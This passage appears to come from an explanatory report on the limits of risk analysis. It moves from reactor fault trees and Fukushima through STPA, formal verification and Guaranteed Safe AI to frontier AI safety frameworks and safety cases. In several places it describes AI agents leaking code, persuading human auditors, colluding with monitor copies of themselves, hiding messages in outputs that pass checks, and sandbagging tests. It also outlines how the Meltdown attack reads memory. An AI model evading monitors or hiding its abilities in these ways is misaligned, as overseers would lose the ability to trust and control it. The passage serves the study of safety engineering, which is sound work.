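On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan. The Fukushima Daiichi plant followed its emergency procedures, and its emergency power worked until a tsunami arrived. Three reactors then lost cooling, and their cores melted. Rasmussen's team had already listed the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a melt. The tsunami mattered because it disabled the backups of several reactors at once. If each reactor had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of melting each year, three particular reactors would all melt in the same year on average once every eight trillion years.

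People had been comparing the study's predictions with experience since before Three Mile Island. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written for the electricity industry, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. The 1981 journal article *WASH-1400* examined the operating record and cited an industry report that disputed only the word "greatly" in the reviewers' verdict.

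Fukushima made the comparison depend on what to count. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so an estimate of one in 20,000 implies an average of 0.75 melts. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design of a kind the study did not cover, gives the following results:

| Unit of counting | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the estimate was right |
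|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| Melted cores | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | 0.7% |

The last figure treats the four melts as independent, but the three at Fukushima were not. Counting accidents is therefore a fairer test of the estimate, and two accidents are compatible with it. Counting cores is better for predicting how many reactors will melt, and that rate falls just outside the factor of five. A critic could also add Chernobyl, while a defender could count only American reactors, which leaves one melt. So few accidents cannot show that the list was complete, and they provide almost no evidence about the one-in-100-million estimate for the deadliest accidents.

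### Completeness uncertainty

NUREG-1855, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2017 guidance, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about sources of risk that a model does not include. It distinguishes known omissions from unknown ones. An omission is known, for example, when a plant has no earthquake analysis or when analysts lack an agreed way to represent the effects of ageing. For known omissions, the guidance allows a bounding analysis, in which engineers check whether the missing item could matter even under pessimistic assumptions.

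Such a calculation is impossible for failures that nobody has thought of. For these, the guidance relies on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same thing. A pipe built to withstand twice its expected pressure can tolerate excess pressure up to that limit, whatever the cause. Monitoring can reveal a problem that the analysts missed, if the problem produces some warning signs before it does serious harm.

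The containment building is the clearest example of a layer that works without a complete list of accident paths. It is nearly airtight, with water sprays and filters inside to trap radioactive material. If containment holds in nine melts out of ten, large releases will be ten times rarer than melts, whatever caused the melting. Making the microbe depend on a synthetic nutrient is the same approach, and it has a similar weakness, since the nine-in-ten figure applies only to causes that leave the containment intact. Rasmussen's team expected the building to fail eventually after a melt, though by then much of the radioactive material would have settled on surfaces inside. Containment worked at Three Mile Island, but large amounts of radioactivity escaped at Fukushima.

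Layers therefore reduce the need for a complete list but do not remove it. Someone still has to ask what could defeat several layers at once, and can miss a fire or flood as easily then as when building a fault tree.

### Starting from unsafe commands

Fault trees are less suited to accidents in which every part works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is instead a method for finding ways people and machines might lose control of a process. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. Other models monitor the agent, and a human auditor checks suspicious work.

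The method has four steps. The analyst first names the losses that nobody will accept, such as the theft of intellectual property, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back. The analyst then takes each command and asks four questions about it. For the command to shut the agent down, the answers are as follows:

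| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The safety team leaves the agent running during a leak |
| Somebody gives it when they should not | The team shuts the agent down when there was no leak |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team waits too long after an attempted leak |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The agent stays off long after the team has dealt with the problem |

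In the last step, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. Mylius suggests that a shutdown might come late because managers want to finish urgent research and security staff lack the authority to overrule them. An instruction to clear the agent's memory might fail because of a bug, and nobody checks that it worked. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. An engineer looking only for broken components could easily miss the delayed shutdown and the persuaded auditor.

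An analyst who asked the same questions about Three Mile Island, first when it would be unsafe to turn off the pumps and then why an operator might do so, could have identified the misleading panel as a possible cause. That is easy to see in hindsight, but an analyst in 1975 would have had hundreds of other commands to consider.

Mylius compares the results with an earlier sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for the same AI system. The analysis added causes that the sketch had not made explicit. This is modest evidence for the method, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The demonstration explored four unsafe commands in depth and did not examine a real company's system. Google provides some practical evidence. Two engineers there, working part-time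 for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that the analysis would probably have prevented.

STPA produces no probabilities, which avoids false precision but makes it harder to decide which problems to fix first. Its four questions also apply only to commands in the diagram. PocketOS lost its database because an access token could delete storage volumes, and its owner did not know this. An analyst who drew the diagram from the owner's description of the system would have left out the delete command.

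### From reactors to AI

The case for using these methods on AI is strongest for the safeguards around a model, such as monitors, access rights and shutdown procedures. People design these safeguards, so they can map them and look for gaps. Mylius argues that a systematic analysis also records which safeguard addresses which danger, so a company can see what to recheck after a change. AI models could do much of the work, because the analysis divides it into small, well-defined questions. Even an incomplete list can help a company, for example by revealing that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown.

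The objection is that an AI agent differs from a pump in ways that matter to the calculation. Engineers know what a pump should do in every situation they care about, and they have failure records for thousands of similar pumps. But people want a capable agent partly because it can find solutions they have not specified. Its failure rate in tests may also be a poor guide to how it will behave in unfamiliar situations or with greater powers. Unlike a pump, an agent working against its overseers might look for the branch that its designers left out.

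Shared causes of failure are also harder to exclude. In the system Mylius analyses, one monitor is a second copy of the untrusted agent. It may have the same blind spots as the first copy or cooperate with it, so multiplying their failure rates would be as wrong as it was for the two badly serviced pumps. AI also has no known equivalent of core melting, a single event that every path to catastrophe must pass through and that engineers could build a container around. Cutting off an agent's access to outside systems comes closest to such a container, but it only works until the agent's output is put to use.

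These objections count heavily against using a tree to claim that an AI catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability, but much less against using one to find weaknesses. Lewis and colleagues similarly argued that where reactor data are inadequate, analysts should still map the possible accident sequences but state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what they cannot.

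## Machine-checked proofs, from verified software to Guaranteed Safe AI

A fault tree may always lack a branch, because it is somebody's description of a physical plant. But a computer program's text and the rules of its programming language determine everything it can do, so a mathematician can sometimes prove that it will never do a certain thing, whatever the input. Computer scientists call this formal verification. They write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a proof that the program meets it. Another program, the proof checker, then checks every step of the proof.

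The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 a research group in Australia completed a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

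The group stated that the proof assumed the compiler translated the C code correctly, some assembly and start-up code was right, and the hardware behaved as described. Later proofs removed some of these assumptions, for example by covering the compiled code. Another proof showed that seL4 can stop one program from obtaining another's data, but the proof's model of the machine left out how long each operation takes.

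### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program obtain secret data by timing the processor. To save time, many processors start the next instructions before they finish checking whether the current one is allowed. If the check fails, the processor throws away the results.

In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read a byte of memory that it isn't allowed to access. Before the processor blocks the read, it fetches the byte and uses it to choose which of 256 other locations to load. The processor cancels these operations, but the data from the chosen location stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The program then times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the fastest read reveals the byte. Spectre uses a similar method to make another program leak its own data.

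This attack works even if the kernel follows its specification exactly. In seL4's model, an instruction either happens or does not, and a cancelled instruction has no effect. A program on an affected chip could therefore read memory that was inaccessible to it in the model, even though the theorem about the model was still true. Reiter's axioms for the frame problem have the same weakness, because they hold only if the modeller has listed every way a thing can change.

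### Proofs for 123 libraries

For years, machine-checked proofs took too much work to use on most software. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project between Anthropic and the company Theorem that took a few weeks.

The project started from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs, which the proof checker Rocq accepted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the exact scope. For each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input under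 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The limits are as follows:

| | Inside the guarantee | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code | What the 239 entry points run | Other functions in the same libraries |
| Program | A single thread | Several threads sharing memory |
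| Machine | A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed memory budget | Other processors, and anything the model omits |
| Result | The program exits normally | The output is correct |

The last row matters most for what "verified" means, because an image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy the guarantee. Claude also had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so in those cases the guarantee applies to the patched code.

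Within its scope, this proves a universal negative that testing could never support. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so even a trillion clean fuzz tests would cover almost none of them. As with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof was possible because the domain is exactly defined.

### What cheap proof leaves to the specification

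Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because the checker will reject any nonsensical proof a model invents and make the model try again. People therefore don't have to read the proofs, which can be very long. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the length of Anthropic's proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion.

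Somebody still has to read the specification, because the checker cannot reject one that is exact but wrong. In November 2026 a Google DeepMind team published proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted material, made up of the specifications and a formal description of how the processor executes instructions. A reviewer who trusts the checker needs to read only the trusted material, but that is still a long document, and a mistake in it could undermine the conclusion. The guarantees also cover only the protocol and its code. For example, they establish that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages, but they cannot stop somebody from photographing the recipient's screen.

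Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a smaller case in which a developer at Anthropic asked a model to formalise a software toolkit and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They praise this as a way to find bugs but deny that it settles whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells help with those tasks, but the Signal figures support their view. If one model writes both the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can also appear in both, and the checker will accept the result.

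Easier proof therefore lets people prove more properties and makes testing a poor substitute wherever an exact property exists, but it does not help them think of properties that nobody has written down.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A group of 17 researchers wants to extend proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system's outputs should take effect only after passing through an arrangement with three parts:

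- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

If M is the set of futures that the world model allows after the AI acts, and K is true of any future that breaks the specification, a full proof establishes that

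for every future w in M, K(w) is false.

This looks like the safety claim that the council wanted for its lake, except that it covers "every future in M" instead of "every consequence". Dalrymple and colleagues address this difference by requiring, in their definition, that the world model include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The verifier cannot check whether the model meets this requirement, because it has access only to the model.

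"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. The scale for world models starts with no model and rises through simulators that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have audited, and models proved faithful to the laws of physics. The top grade is for a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no model. Specifications range from none to an encoding of everything people might want in all contexts. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least be able to calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered.

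The world model can be a sound over-approximation, which allows every future that could really happen and perhaps many that could not, so it does not have to predict exactly what will happen. If W is the set of futures that are really possible and M is the set the model allows, soundness means that W is contained in M. Then if no future in M is harmful, no future in W is either. The model can cover human behavior by allowing people to do anything within stated limits, without predicting what they will choose.

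The 2025 reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a test for engineered viruses that would compare every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. The test would raise false alarms, rejecting some useful gene therapies, and the reply acknowledges that such a test is beyond current abilities. Even a perfect version would pass a virus that destroys wheat, because the test models only human cells.

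A clever AI might also hide a harmful message in a solution that passes every check. The reply proposes proving that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so the reply also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry.

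### A worked example with a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres and currently contains 50. Each minute, the AI chooses an inflow u between 0 and 10, and the town uses an unknown amount d between 2 and 6. If xₜ is the level at minute t, the world model is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ − dₜ, with 2 ≤ dₜ ≤ 6.

The model is sound if people's total water use always stays within the range from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes the level. It does not predict when people will take showers.

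The AI's task is to reach a level of 70 within five minutes while avoiding an overflow. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. The AI proposes an inflow of 10 until a reading is at least 70, then an inflow of 2. At an inflow of 10, the level rises by 4 to 8 each minute, so it reaches 70 within five minutes. The level was below 70 at the previous reading, so it is below 78 when the inflow drops to 2. From then on, the inflow never exceeds the town's use, so the level cannot rise. This proof covers every pattern of demand within the limits, including patterns that have never occurred in the town.

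Now suppose that a more advanced AI chooses the inflow by reasoning that nobody can analyse. The reply to critics recommends an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which a simple backup controller takes over when necessary. Here the backup closes a separate valve, which takes two minutes. In the worst case, 10 cubic metres a minute still come in while the valve closes and the town uses only 2, so the level rises by 2 × (10 − 2) = 16. The backup can therefore prevent an overflow from any level up to 84. The verifier allows the AI's next choice only if

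xₜ + uₜ − 2 ≤ 84,

and otherwise hands control to the backup. At a level of 78, it would allow an inflow of 8 but not 10. The verifier looks only one minute ahead, yet the tank never overflows in the model, because every step the AI takes leaves the backup enough room. This answers the complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless.

A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with actual readings. If the level is 60 and the inflow is 4, the next reading should be between 58 and 62. Suppose it is 67, because a storm is pouring 5 cubic metres a minute through a broken hatch. The monitor detects the mismatch and switches to the backup. But even with the valve shut, the storm adds 5 a minute while the town uses 2, so the tank will overflow if the rain lasts. The proof that the backup works relied on the same model, which the reading has just shown to be wrong. A drain near the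 rim would help more, because it removes excess water from any source, up to its capacity.

The specification also has gaps. It forbids only overflow, so it permits the backup to keep the valve shut even if the town runs out of water. At the highest demand, a tank at 84 would be empty 14 minutes after the valve closed. The monitor also would not react to poison in the water, because poison does not change the level.

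### Short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues also include a formula for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 per minute, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Period | Steps | Probability of meeting the specification is at least |
|---|---|---|
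| One hour | 60 | 99.4% |
| One day | 1,440 | 86.6% |
| One week | 10,080 | 36.5% |
| One year | 525,600 | Practically zero |

The formula gives a lower limit, because a system may well stay safe even when its model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewing a one-hour guarantee all year does not by itself improve on the last row, since the number of steps is the same. Renewal helps if people use the pauses to find and correct mistakes in the model. The proof also does not give ε a value, so somebody has to estimate how often the world will do something the model does not allow. This is the same problem as estimating P(U), the chance of catastrophe by an unlisted route.

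In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to develop such tools.

### Proofs about models and open worlds

The software engineer Andrew Dickson objects that such guarantees apply to simplified models, not to the world. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars. Engineers verified the design of its onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Dickson adds that proofs about the physical world would require very detailed data about its starting conditions.

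*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about models but denies that this makes them useless. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without being exact. The reply is right that a proof does not need complete data, since the verifier in the tank example did not need to know about every tap in town.

A safety proof does need correct limits on its model's error, and the reply's example of a good model lacks them. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the reply acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the simulation can be wrong. A safety proof would need a limit on that error that holds in every rally, which is a stricter requirement than a success criterion such as winning most games.

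Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. The reply points to cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that extend down to the sensors and chips, because attackers have already hacked verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. That would narrow the gap that Spectre and Meltdown exploited, provided the physical model includes the property an attacker uses.

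In a more general defence, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This argument works for an AI that deliberately takes control, but not for accidents, because a plan can succeed and still cause a catastrophe that the planner's model leaves out, as happened with CFCs and the ozone layer.

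The computer scientist Tom Dietterich goes further than Dickson: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require a perfect measure of the gaps in the system's knowledge, which he considers impossible. New kinds of objects and behaviour keep appearing, and a system cannot reliably recognise them as new if its sensors and concepts do not distinguish them from familiar ones.

The reply mainly narrows the claim. Designers don't have to define safety in general if they can specify states that a particular system must avoid, or states from which a backup can recover. The approach suits fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The reply also excludes AI systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles, since those could act in ways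 that no existing model describes.

Within those limits the reply is convincing, and many narrow guarantees could together be valuable, for example by making water and power systems much harder to attack. But the reply does not refute Dietterich's claim about open worlds. It also covers less than the 2024 paper, whose examples include a household robot that ensures no harm comes to people and a "climate agent" that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. The microbe for the lake is closer to those examples than to a water tank. Biologists could model its growth, but they could not show that the model covered everything the microbe might do.

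### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. If this were right, every proof of safety would leave some harm uncovered, however good the world model.

The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether a case is harmful. Its entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks. The mutual information I(O;I) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. (The letter I stands both for mutual information and, inside the brackets, for the specification.) Young's theorem is that whenever harm is external to the specification,

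I(O;I) < H(O).

A weaker version, with ≤ in place of <, follows from information theory, because knowing the specification cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. The difference between the two sides is H(O|I), the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification. To prove the strict inequality, Young has to show that some uncertainty always remains.

The proof is a two-sentence sketch: harm is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks, but a perfect specification would lack none, so no specification is perfect. The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to establish. A document can completely record a fact that is external to it in the ordinary sense, meaning that the document does not make the fact true.

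A counterexample is a cupboard of four bottles, two of which contain poison regardless of any rule. If a person picks a bottle at random, H(O) is 1 bit. A chemist tests all four and writes a rule that forbids exactly the two poisonous ones. The rule removes all the uncertainty, so I(O;I) is also 1 bit, and the strict inequality is false. The theorem also fails if no bottle contains poison, because H(O) is then zero and mutual information cannot be negative.

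Young also proposes dividing I(O;I) by H(O) to get a "safety-capability ratio", and calls systems with a lower ratio more dangerous. The same cupboard shows why this does not work:

| Rule | Ratio | Does it allow poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the two poisonous bottles | 1 | No |
| Forbid only one of the poisonous bottles | 0.31 | Yes |
| Forbid both poisonous bottles and one harmless one | 0.31 | No |
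| Forbid all four | 0 | No |
| Forbid only the two harmless bottles | 1 | Yes |

The ratio measures how much information the rule gives about which bottles are poisonous, so a rule that gets every bottle wrong scores as high as one that gets every bottle right. The ratio also doesn't distinguish missed dangers from needless bans, whereas sound over-approximation accepts needless bans in order to avoid missing dangers.

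A specification can only use the features that its language describes. If two cases share all those features but only one is harmful, every rule in that language must treat them the same way. For example, the council's model has no term for the microbe's toxin, so it could describe a poisoned lake and a healthy one identically. A rule that forbids both is safe, but then the council can never approve the healthy lake. In an open-ended domain, nobody has a complete list of harmful cases to check the features against, so a specification may be complete without anyone being able to confirm it.

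Young is also right that people disagree about what harm means. In one of Young's examples, a hospital must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. A rule that forbids everything anyone would call harm does not help here, because it forbids both choices.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a different limit, related to Gödel's theorem that formal systems leave some truths unproved. No fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This limit is less threatening because it concerns safe cases that the verifier fails to approve, not dangerous ones that it lets through. Someone judging a particular plan may never get an answer, but if other plans are acceptable, they can ask for a simpler one that the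 verifier can certify.

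## How frontier AI developers and laws name the dangers to check

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have no proof that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Many instead publish a frontier safety framework, which names a few dangers, sets a threshold for each and explains what the company will do if a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

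### From "no catastrophe" to a test score

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind picks an area of danger, such as cyberattacks, and identifies "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm there. It then defines a Critical Capability Level, the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. Testers look for those abilities and use an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. If a model reaches the level, the company has to apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

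If Cᵢ stands for the abilities needed for the i-th listed danger, the framework replaces "no catastrophe" with a more modest claim:

for each listed danger i, either the model lacks Cᵢ or the safeguards against danger i are adequate.

Staff can check a model against the list of dangers before a release, because the list is short and each item has its own tests. But the check rules out a catastrophe only if every possible catastrophe would involve a listed danger. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the abilities needed for the severe scenarios. This reasoning is sound for the scenarios the company has written down. Extending it to all other scenarios requires a closed-world assumption, which treats any danger not on the list as absent.

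Some thresholds are much more exact than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it by doubling the rate of AI progress, so that two ordinary years of progress happen in one. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The policy's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons is less exact because it requires a judgment about whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

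### Three companies' lists

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | How the company looks for others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; new kinds of these weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Regular reports must give the criteria for choosing which risks to assess |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | "Research Categories" for less understood dangers |
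| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Continuing research, with updates "as appropriate" |

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developers' lists of dangers overlap, but a danger can have a threshold at one company and none at another. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first rated a model at the highest level of danger. Anthropic addresses some other concerns through separate policies, such as its rules for users.

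The lists also change in different directions. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. Five months later, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported on Google's category for "harmful manipulation", which covers the misuse of models to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable before OpenAI tracks it. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a list that depends on tests, but it excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, however serious. OpenAI keeps some such dangers in its Research Categories, for which it develops threat models and tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess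 advanced AI capabilities*. This helps with dangers researchers have noticed but do not yet understand.

Google DeepMind comes closest to describing a search for dangers. Its staff consider "a wide range of risks", using internal lists, their own expertise and outside research, and keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk. But its framework gives no schedule or method for this work. Anthropic's policy requires staff to look for gaps in each report's analysis and provides for outside reviewers in some cases. These checks could expose a poor choice of dangers, although reviewers mostly respond to what the company has written.

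Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its list of dangers to check may soon change.

### Two laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

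- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Suppose the AI system that advised the town council recommended its microbe in good faith, and the dying algae poisoned the water and killed 60 people. That is enough deaths for the definition, but on a plain reading the definition doesn't cover them, because the microbe is not a weapon and the AI neither committed a crime nor escaped control. The word "foreseeable" also excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "a single incident" excludes 10,000 separate accidents that each kill one person.

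Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms than SB 53 does, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Sixty deaths would be far below that standard, but a gradual breakdown of global systems could meet it without any single incident. Anthropic therefore covers SB 53 in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

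Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code names four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also identify other systemic risks. They start from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and consider what they know about the model and about past incidents and near misses. Some of their testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

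The poisoned lake would count as a risk to public health. The code can require a company to search for such risks, but it would not require action on this one unless someone at the company thought of it and judged it systemic.

### An argument that a model cannot do something

Companies and regulators have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, from older industries. Its formal use began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. If a model can do it, the developer can argue instead that safeguards will prevent harm (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to try (an alignment argument).

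Consider an invented argument that a model cannot break into well-protected computer systems by itself. It needs four claims, and each is open to doubt:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in requires finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Attack scenarios written by experts | The model could trick an employee into revealing a password |
| The test tasks are no harder than a real break-in | Comparisons with past attacks | The test gives the model fewer tools than an attacker would |
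| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of prompts, tools and attempts | The model did worse than it could |
| The model failed the tasks | Test results | The scoring program missed a successful attack |

If all four claims are true, the conclusion follows, because a model that fails at something easier should also fail at the real attack. The test results directly support only the last claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument of this kind for basing its claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

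The third claim is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt at a break-in. If testers let it try 30 times, it has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of failing every time. An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also tell when an attempt has worked, because it gives them access to the system, and can discard the failures. A clear success criterion therefore makes a weak ability much more dangerous.

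In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as running a model many times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also warns that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will. A model might also hide its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More attempts would not fix that, because the model could fail deliberately every time.

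Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability also stop working as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automating AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to rely on stronger safeguards. Constantin had reported in August that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

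### Recording doubts as defeaters

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim. In the invented argument, "the model could trick an employee into revealing a password" is a defeater for the claim that a break-in requires unknown flaws. The developer records the defeater beside the claim and must answer it with evidence, change the argument or accept the doubt as a remaining risk. A reviewer can then see which doubts the developer considered and which it left open.

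Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tested this approach on a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write its product code, but the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. One claim in the safety case is that the company can take the agent down if something goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues examine three challenges to this claim: there is a delay between noticing a problem and responding, the agent's abilities may grow during the period the claim covers, and the agent's code is already in robots that customers have bought.

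The last challenge resembles the council's problem with a microbe it cannot call back. It also shows why written doubts are useful, since a plan to switch the agent off can seem complete when nobody has asked what happens to the code the agent has already written.

Barrett and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to list what they do not understand and to say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues treat unease as a prompt to look for defeaters, which could draw attention to a danger before anyone can describe it properly. But a list of defeaters contains only the doubts somebody has had, so an empty list may mean that the argument is sound or that nobody looked hard enough.

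### The shape of a risk report

In 2026 Anthropic published the first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy. The report focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The current policy requires such reports to cover at least four threats. For each, it also recommends a claim that a frontier developer should support with a strong argument:

| Threat | Recommended claim |
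|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New kinds of these weapons | The same, but to a higher standard that covers well-funded teams |
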